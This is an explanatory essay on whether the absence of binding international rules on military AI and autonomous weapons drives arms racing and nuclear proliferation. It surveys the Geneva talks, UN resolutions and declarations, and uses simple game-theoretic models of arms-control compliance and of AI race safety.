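# Military AI without binding international rules: effects on arms racing and the spread of nuclear weapons

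## The question, its terms and the rules that exist

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, plan supply runs and propose targets, and some weapons use it to find and strike a target after launch. No treaty deals specifically with these uses. States have agreed binding limits on chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers, and since 2014 their diplomats have met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select targets without human input. As of December 2026, those meetings have not produced any binding rules.

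Worries about the gap usually run three claims together:

1. Without binding rules, military AI spreads faster, and rivals race each other to field it.
2. Without binding rules on AI, states that already have nuclear weapons build more of them or keep them readier to fire.
3. Without binding rules on AI, states that have no nuclear weapons find it easier to get them.

A reader can accept any one of these three claims and reject the other two. For example, a rule that slowed the sale of autonomous drones might have no effect on nuclear weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), quotes a passage in which the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee named "the risk of an emerging arms race" and proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" among its concerns. Because the passage is about autonomous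 weapons, it gives some diplomatic support to the worry about military AI spreading, but none to either claim about nuclear weapons.

Claims about nuclear weapons also need an extra step of argument, because these weapons have their own treaties. The lack of an AI treaty can affect them only through something AI does, such as making a government fear that its missiles would not survive an attack, or helping engineers hide an enrichment plant. Anyone who claims such an effect has to show that AI does this and that a rule on AI would have stopped it.

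All three compare the actual world with one in which the rules exist. Military AI has spread while no treaty covered it, but it might have spread just as fast under a treaty that the main buyers ignored or never joined, so its spread alone does not show that the lack of a treaty sped it up.

### What the terms mean

*Military AI* is AI that armed forces or security services use, for anything from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva worked for years on its own wording. Its draft *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without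 human intervention.

The two categories overlap only partly. The Turkish news site Anews points out that a remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. The Israeli Harpy, a munition from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source. It is autonomous in the relevant sense but needs nothing that anyone today would call AI. Most military AI is used for tasks far removed from firing weapons.

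A *decision-support system* falls between the two. It is software that sorts information or recommends actions, including targets, to a human who decides. Researchers from the Asser Institute (2026), a centre for international law in The Hague, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that such software raises separate questions and deserves separate attention. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover an officer who approves a machine's target list at a few seconds a name, because the officer still counts as the human who decides.

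*Horizontal proliferation* is the spread of a weapon or capability to states or groups that did not have it, and *vertical proliferation* is growth or improvement in the arsenal of a state that already has the weapon. Pakistan's first nuclear test in 1998 was an example of horizontal proliferation, while China's addition of missile silos this decade is an example of vertical proliferation. The general term "nuclear proliferation" can obscure this difference, but the second and third claims above concern different kinds.

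An *arms race* is a build-up in which rivals arm faster in response to each other. Two neighbours that both buy drones because drones have become cheap may not be racing. Showing that a race exists requires evidence of a reaction, such as a programme that one government started or enlarged after learning of the other side's.

States can react this way even when none of them wants a war. In a *security dilemma*, one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they arm too. Suppose a state installs an AI-guided air defence purely to protect its cities. Its neighbour, which relied on its missiles getting through, now has a weaker deterrent and orders more missiles. The first state takes the order as proof that it was right to worry. The political scientist John Herz named the problem in 1950. In a 1978 article that is still the field's starting point, Robert Jervis argued that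 the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Software seems to make that distinction especially hard, since the same image-recognition model can guide an interceptor or a strike drone.

*Nuclear command and control* covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order or withhold nuclear use. A *second-strike force* consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, typically missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. A government that doubts that this force would survive may adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing after it detects incoming missiles but before they land. This leaves minutes to find out whether the warning is real. AI could affect all three, for example by helping an adversary find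 the submarines or by supplying information to the warning system used in the launch decision.

The last group of terms covers remedies. A *binding rule* is an obligation under international law. Breaking one is unlawful, whereas a state can abandon a declaration or a guideline without breaking the law. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The best-known example is the system of *safeguards*, the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. A *confidence-building measure*, such as a notification, a data exchange or a hotline, makes states less likely to misread each other but does not limit weapons.

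### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs every attack in an armed conflict, including attacks that use AI. As Anews sets out, parties must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people and states, so an army cannot defend an unlawful attack by arguing that software chose the target.

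It is less clear how these rules apply to a weapon that picks its own target. An operator might, for example, release a munition over a district to search for armoured vehicles for two hours, without knowing which vehicle it will strike, when, or who will be standing beside it. Proportionality requires a judgement that the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Here somebody has to make that judgement in advance for the whole district and the full two hours, and it may be out of date after ten minutes if a bus stops near a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, bases much of its case for new rules on this unpredictability. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasts such weapons with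 a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee.

International law also applies before a weapon is used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

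These weapons reviews are legally binding, but they constrain AI only weakly. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results, and no outside body can require it to share them. Engineers may retrain a system a month after it passes review, and it isn't settled how much retraining makes it a new weapon. It is also unclear whether a program that only ranks targets counts as a "means or method of warfare", so a ministry that reads the phrase narrowly may deploy its decision-support software without a review.

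Another limitation of the laws of war matters more for the claims about racing. These laws regulate how states fight, but they do not limit how many autonomous weapons a state may own, where it may station them or to whom it may sell them, unless the weapon is unlawful in itself or the seller knows that the buyer will commit crimes with it. A state could obey all these rules and still buy ten thousand autonomous drones because its neighbour had done so.

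### AI laws that stop at the barracks gate

The recent wave of AI legislation has deliberately left open the gap in binding rules on military AI.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI statute in force anywhere. Under Article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a military system is later used for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, the Act covers that use, according to its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles). The recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains each member state's own responsibility and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law, however, has no binding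 instrument on military AI.

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention's scope, so the treaty does not cover an army's targeting software. Article 3(2) also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, such as an intelligence agency's use of AI, but on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human-rights obligations.

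United Nations texts on AI also repeatedly exclude military use, although the governments writing them disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian-drafted resolution calling for wider access to AI for developing countries. The text expressly excludes military use, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

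### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have come close to drafting rules in only one forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW dates from 1980 and prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a state is bound only by the protocols it accepts. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

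The expert group's 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without prejudging whether that instrument would be a treaty, a code of conduct or something else. The group finished in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, and the group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript from the following week. After more than ten years, states had agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of what rules about them might contain.

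The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November, had to decide what to do with the list. These conferences are held every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the week.

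The conference did not agree to "negotiate" an instrument. Its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some delegations objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The conference settled on a weaker verb, which AP quotes as "elaborate" and Yeni Şafak as "develop"; the two may be translations of the same French word. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, with a protocol as one option. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. Both governments say that existing law suffices, though their reasons differ in part from those of the smaller sceptics.

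Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and, according to Anews, insisted that the way to a binding instrument is still open. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told AP that states were "pushing the can down the road". The new mandate goes further than the 2023 wording because the group moves from listing elements of an instrument to writing it, and must address its legal status by a fixed date. But every step still requires consensus, so the states that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also refuse "protocol" in 2028. Under the same rule, procedural disputes that week kept the conference from its ordinary business of reviewing how states had carried out the convention's existing protocols.

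Even if the parties to the CCW adopted a new protocol, it would enter into force only six months after twenty states had notified their consent to it. If they adopted one at the end of 2028 and twenty states consented immediately, it would bind those twenty from the middle of 2029. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998, although it was a narrow ban on a weapon that hardly anyone had fielded.

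The treaty under discussion in Geneva would also cover less than the phrase "rules on military AI" suggests, because the group's mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons. Software that recommends targets to a human would fall outside that mandate under the group's own definition, and so would intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber operations and nearly everything that AI might do inside nuclear command and control. If the lack of a treaty is to blame for nuclear dangers, the missing treaty is probably a different one.

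### The votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show more clearly what most governments want, but it cannot make law for them. According to Computer Weekly's coverage of the first vote, only Security Council resolutions bind states, while the Assembly's resolutions express an opinion and direct the UN's own work.

UN member states have voted on autonomous weapons in four rounds, one each year from 2023 to 2026. The General Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, approved the first resolution in autumn 2023. In the debate, Egypt's delegate insisted that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December with 152 votes in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots*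 (2024). In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Human Rights Watch noted that it set up a new forum for discussion under UN auspices. The third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 the First Committee voted again, with 163 states in favour.

Vote totals have barely changed since 2024, but there has been some movement, because the majority now supports a stronger demand. The 2023 resolution did not call for negotiations. In 2025 the Assembly asked the Geneva group to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiations". By October 2026 the committee was explicitly calling for negotiations.

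The opponents have also changed, which seems the more important shift. The United States supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it voted against, alongside Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while China, Iran, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were among those abstaining (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five opponents in October 2026. Several of the most important states in the arms race are not among the 163 in favour, and this matters more for the race than the 163 to 5 margin.

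Military AI as a whole, beyond weapons that fire themselves, has its own and younger line of resolutions. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, trace the sequence. In 2024 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states and others and to report on them; in 2025 it mandated a three-day informal exchange in Geneva to talk the report over. The 2025 resolution passed by 167 to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, with Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstaining. (A resolution adopted at the same meeting, on human control over AI in nuclear command systems, drew a much more divided 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions.)

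The exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, count it as a new forum for working out norms on military AI. That is fair, but the exchange was a discussion rather than a negotiation, and it had no power to draft anything. In the First Committee's debate that October, Pakistan observed that armies already use AI to identify targets, and the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing states, insisted on human control. According to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the United States replied that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain.

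The Assembly could also launch treaty negotiations itself by majority vote, which no single state could veto. Stop Killer Robots raised this option before the Review Conference. The Assembly has bypassed a blocked consensus before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, and within days its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying. Majority voting therefore stops the big military powers from blocking a treaty, but they can still stay out of it. Evidence is needed to judge whether a treaty without them would slow arms racing or the spread of nuclear weapons.

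### Declarations and summits

Outside the UN, governments have written broader texts on military AI than anything in Geneva, and they managed it by making them voluntary.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than fifty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states undertake to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life, train the people who rely on them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A careful defence ministry would do most of this anyway. The declaration does not limit what a state may build, has no procedure for checking compliance, and by its own terms creates no legal obligations.

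A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, began the same month in The Hague. Their closing documents are also voluntary, so the signatures show how far governments will go when their commitments have almost no consequences. The United States and China both endorsed a short call to action at The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a fuller "Blueprint for Action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a set of principles that include human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, and neither the United States nor China signed. Russia has endorsed none of the three texts. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

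In two settings, the United States supported texts on military AI up to 2024 and has refused to support them since. This pattern is stronger evidence of a change in policy than a single refusal, which may only reflect a government's dislike of the wording, the host or multilateral texts in general. The Hague was the only summit at which both the United States and China supported the text.

| Instrument | What it covers | Legal force | Major absentees or opponents |
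|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I | Conduct in armed conflict, with any technology; the protocol adds weapons reviews | Binding | The United States, Israel, India and Pakistan are outside the protocol |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, existing protocols | Mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and others; no protocol on AI or autonomy | Binding on states that accept each protocol | Iran and North Korea |
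| CCW expert group, mandate for 2027–2028 | Lethal autonomous weapons | None yet; recommendation on legal form due in 2028 | The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Not binding | Against: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States; China abstained |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2025 | All military AI | Not binding | Against: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
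| Political Declaration, 2023 | All military AI | Not binding | China and Russia |
| REAIM summit text, A Coruña, 2026 | All military AI | Not binding | The United States, China and Russia |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Civilian AI; excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Binding within the EU | Armed forces are outside its scope |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | AI and human rights; excludes national defence, with a partial exemption for national security | Binding on parties once in force | Armed forces are outside its scope |

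## The case that missing rules speed up the race

The best-known advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons believe that the lack of one makes military competition worse. In a joint appeal in August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the ICRC, wrote that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway" and urged states to set limits before the weapons "proliferated beyond control". Stop Killer Robots (2024) had told the General Assembly's First Committee that heavy investment by militarised countries showed that states were competing for advantage through autonomy.

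Advocates of a treaty say little about how its absence would cause a race, because their case is mostly humanitarian: harm to civilians, blurred responsibility and the moral objection to machines that kill. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) attributes the spread of these weapons to a growing number of conflicts and an arms race, but does not explain what drives the race. The strongest version of the argument has to be pieced together from the advocates' statements, work by AI researchers and elementary game theory.

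### What the advocates are asking for

The ICRC proposes to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects are too unpredictable. The rest would stay legal, within limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. A munition that attacks radars, such as the Harpy, would presumably remain legal under such a treaty.

The draft before the Geneva expert group in August 2026 fell short of this. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepted it as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions. The first would forbid states to develop or use weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The second, found in earlier drafts, would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian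 bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but the troops may have got off by the time a munition finds it. The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft's requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and called for the one-year negotiation to go ahead without unwilling states if necessary. It cited Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties (65 or more) can trigger a negotiating conference open to all states. The November Review Conference agreed on less than this, and the ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, according to Anews.

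Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) approach the problem from machine learning in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They would prefer to ban any weapon that makes a lethal decision without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. Failing that, they want armies to deploy autonomous weapons only alongside a meaningful human presence on the battlefield, experts to agree on graded levels of autonomy, and governments to disclose what they field. But they consider the global spread of these weapons inevitable and hope instead to change how states use them and how hard states race. Their paper therefore gives little support to the idea that a treaty would stop the weapons from spreading.

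### How the gap could feed a race

A defence planner who cannot tell how autonomous a rival's drones are has to guess, and underestimating them could lose a battle. The hardware reveals little, because the same airframe can wait for a human's approval or attack without it, depending on its software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it in combat without oversight. So the planner assumes the worst and orders weapons to match, which sets off a security dilemma. If both sides agreed on levels of autonomy and disclosed their deployments, they would have less to guess about. Each side would have to believe the other's disclosures, which would probably require some form of inspection.

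The longer states go without a rule, the more their own practice sets the standard. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that governments need to set limits on autonomy before weapons that exceed them reach combat, because returning to lower autonomy afterwards is much harder. An army that has rebuilt its tactics around a weapon will defend it in negotiations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also say that "human in the loop" once implied hands-on remote control and increasingly means a person pressing a button with little idea of what the machine is doing. In November 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made the same point about delay, as Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports.

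The ICRC cites the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons had spread, as a precedent for acting early. The comparison is weaker for autonomous weapons in general, which the ICRC itself calls "already a reality". It better fits the narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since Guterres and Spoljaric describe such targeting as a line the world is close to crossing. Even for that ban, the time to act early may be running out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a survey of loitering munitions, drones that circle and then crash into a target, in which at least 14 models besides Turkey's Kargu-2 had specifications suggesting that they could attack individual people autonomously.

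Racing can also make the weapons worse. A ministry that expects its rival to field a new targeting system in spring has a reason to skip the last six months of trials. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* warns that geopolitical competition makes armies more likely to use AI in complex settings it is not suited for. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a summary of governments' views, lists both poor testing and the emergence of an arms race among their concerns. If a treaty made both sides complete the trials, neither would fall behind by doing so. National weapons reviews cannot give states this assurance, because no state can see whether another's review was serious.

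The need for speed in battle adds a different pressure. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026), published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing for "decision advantage", the ability to process information and act faster than the enemy. An army that keeps a careful human check acts more slowly, which puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. A rule that held all of them to the same check would remove that disadvantage. Most of the article is about nuclear operations, where Kimball wants a commitment, ideally binding, to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to drone squadrons.

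Governments told the UN that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that integrate AI. The Arms Trade Treaty covers much of the hardware, but its tests for approving exports do not depend on how a weapon finds its target. A ban might also stigmatise the trade, giving banks and component makers a reason to avoid it. Without a ban, the ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to obtain the weapons too.

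This seems the weakest part of the case. The ICRC's proposed paragraph forbids states to "develop and use" anti-personnel systems but does not mention selling them, whereas the blinding-laser protocol explicitly prohibits transfers. The components are also ordinary. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms and whose onboard computer performs about 100 trillion operations a second. The threshold for American export controls on chips was 4,800 trillion. The researchers therefore call hardware restrictions futile and think states would do better to guard trained weapon models and military datasets.

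### When two states would hold back

The argument so far assumes that a state would rather hold back if its rival did too. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw on the economist Thomas Schelling for the idea behind arms control, which is that war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can both gain from an agreement. A small game shows when they would keep such an agreement.

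Suppose states A and B each decide whether to field a new class of autonomous weapon. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how such a choice works.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A is better off arming either way, and so is B, so both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not solve it, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gets more by arming.

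Now let them sign a treaty. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and a cheat they catch loses L. Against a partner that complies, cheating is worth 4 − qL on average, while compliance is worth 3. Restraint therefore holds when

4 − qL ≤ 3, or qL ≥ 1.

The inspectors have to catch at least half of all cheating if L = 2, and at least a quarter if L = 4. If L is below 1, no inspectorate could sustain the treaty, because q, the share of cheating it catches, cannot exceed 1.

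L = 2 is a natural value to try. It describes the case where the only consequence of cheating is that the rival finds out in time to arm as well, so the cheat gets 2 instead of 4. The treaty then needs only a 50% chance of early discovery, with no court or sanctions.

A treaty without inspection does not raise q, because the two states would still rely on the spies they already had to detect violations. It has to work by raising L instead. A state that breaks a binding rule may lose allies, trade or standing in a way that a state dropping a declaration would not, which is the main reason to want a binding rule. Neither of the ICRC's two additions provides for inspection. Fujimoto and Benz consider verification indispensable and doubt that anyone can yet do it for advanced military AI.

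The result changes if arming alone is worth less than mutual restraint, say 2.5 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. A state whose rival holds back now prefers to hold back too (3 against 2.5), while a state whose rival arms still prefers to arm (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, and which one the states reach depends on what they expect of each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 3p + (1 − p) to A and arming is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is at least as good as arming when p is two thirds or more.

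This is an assurance game, which Jervis discussed in his 1978 article under its older name, the stag hunt. The worst-case planning described above is harmful in this game because a planner who rates the chance of B's restraint at one half will arm, even though both states would have preferred that neither had the weapons. Each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, so no threat of a penalty is needed.

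Military AI may sometimes fit this second game. A lead in software may not last, because rivals can copy or steal it. A badly tested weapon can hit its owner's troops, and some weapons may end up with insurgents. If a government took these risks seriously, its expected payoff from arming alone could well fall from 4 to below 3.

But the assurance game only partly supports the case for a treaty. If states lack only confidence in each other, a declaration, a data exchange or a hotline might supply it without a binding rule. The prisoner's dilemma makes a better case for binding law, but that law would probably need inspectors, or penalties severe enough to make up for weak inspections.

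### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

In both games, it helps to know more about the other side. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to be careful about this conclusion. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests that the model could apply to other technology races with a large prize for coming first.

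Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

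Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. It also runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n equal teams. Gain and loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 therefore take every precaution. Five such teams settle at s = 0.4, and 60% of their races end in disaster. Safety also falls when μ is small, because skill then counts for little and cutting corners for a lot.

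If every team can see the others' capability, a runner-up that trails the leader by Δ can overtake only by accepting a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which overtaking is not worth that risk to the runner-up. This level is s = Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leader far in front can therefore be careful, but with full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, it runs a 90% risk of disaster. The teams were safer when they could not see each other's capability because none of them knew that the race was close.

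The paper also treats a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A defence ministry usually has some idea of how good its own weapons are, so the last two rows matter most. Between bitter rivals whose skill counts for a lot, revealing everyone's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%. The same disclosure lowers the risk from 78% to 67% where enmity is lower and corner-cutting helps more. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in all three information cases, which is an argument for diplomacy even when it produces no limits.

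Military procurement differs from the race in the model in ways that should weaken the effect. It has no single finishing line, and the state that comes second still gets its weapon. In the model, teams also know the true range of capabilities, so it leaves out planners who assume the worst about what they cannot see. Disclosure could calm such planners. The model therefore does not show how large the danger is for armies, or that secrecy is safer on balance.

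Transparency may not always help. Telling a rival that a weapon stays within an agreed limit raises q in the treaty game, but telling it how close a swarm is to working may reveal that the race is tight and encourage it to skip trials. Simmons-Edler and colleagues ask for international transparency about "broad capabilities", which is the riskier kind. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools in their nuclear operations and on how they reduce the risks, with independent audits. His proposal focuses more on precautions than on progress, so it should carry less of this risk. In practice, the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who examines a weapon closely enough to check a limit will also learn how good it is.

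### What the argument has to show

Those who argue that missing rules speed up the race must show that the racing states would have held back if a rule had existed. This requires that the rule would have bound those states, or at least influenced them.

That is a problem for the plan to go ahead with a treaty without unwilling governments. In the two-state game, a treaty among other countries changes nothing for A and B unless it makes arming more expensive for them, for example by deterring their customers and suppliers. Such a treaty might still slow sales to smaller armies, but it would do much less to slow a contest between the United States, Russia and China if none of them joined.

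The most useful evidence would be a weapons programme that a government cancelled or cut back because of a rule and would otherwise have kept. Blinding lasers come close. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people. The US Army cancelled its programme that autumn, around the time states adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. But both armies could do without the weapon. A drone that still finds its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link is far more valuable to them, and the advocates need a case in which states gave up a weapon they valued that much.

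## The case that rivalry drives the race, whatever the rules

Treaty sceptics argue that governments accept limits on weapons they can spare, such as blinding lasers, but refuse limits on those they expect to need against an enemy. If they are right, the lack of rules on military AI does not explain why states are arming, and new rules would not slow them down.

Three arguments lead to this conclusion. Some governments say that existing law already covers the weapons, and that a ministry can update its own guidance faster than diplomats can amend a treaty. Followers of the British-American strategist Colin Gray say that political hostility causes both the arming and the failure to agree on rules. Others fear that a treaty would restrain the states that obey it while their enemies cheat. The arguments do not fit together especially well, because a government that relies on existing law presumably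 thinks that law restrains armies, and Gray's followers doubt that it does.

### What the reluctant governments say

At a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. He also called it counterproductive to discuss these weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum where Russia has a veto.

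Russia used its veto at the Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026), who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes the conference's last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By about two in the morning, the majority had dropped its demand for a treaty and asked only to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and its head of delegation is said to have explained that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations.

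*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarises the 2025 talks. The United States argued that human judgement and control are useful guidance for complying with humanitarian law but that the law does not currently require them. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC replied that the law already implies them. If the United States is right, a treaty requiring human control would create a new duty. So when it says that existing law suffices, it means that this duty is unnecessary.

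The United States relies instead on national guidance, mainly a Pentagon directive that requires human judgement over autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. A ministry can revise a directive quickly enough to keep up with technology, which isn't possible with a treaty, but it can loosen the directive just as quickly.

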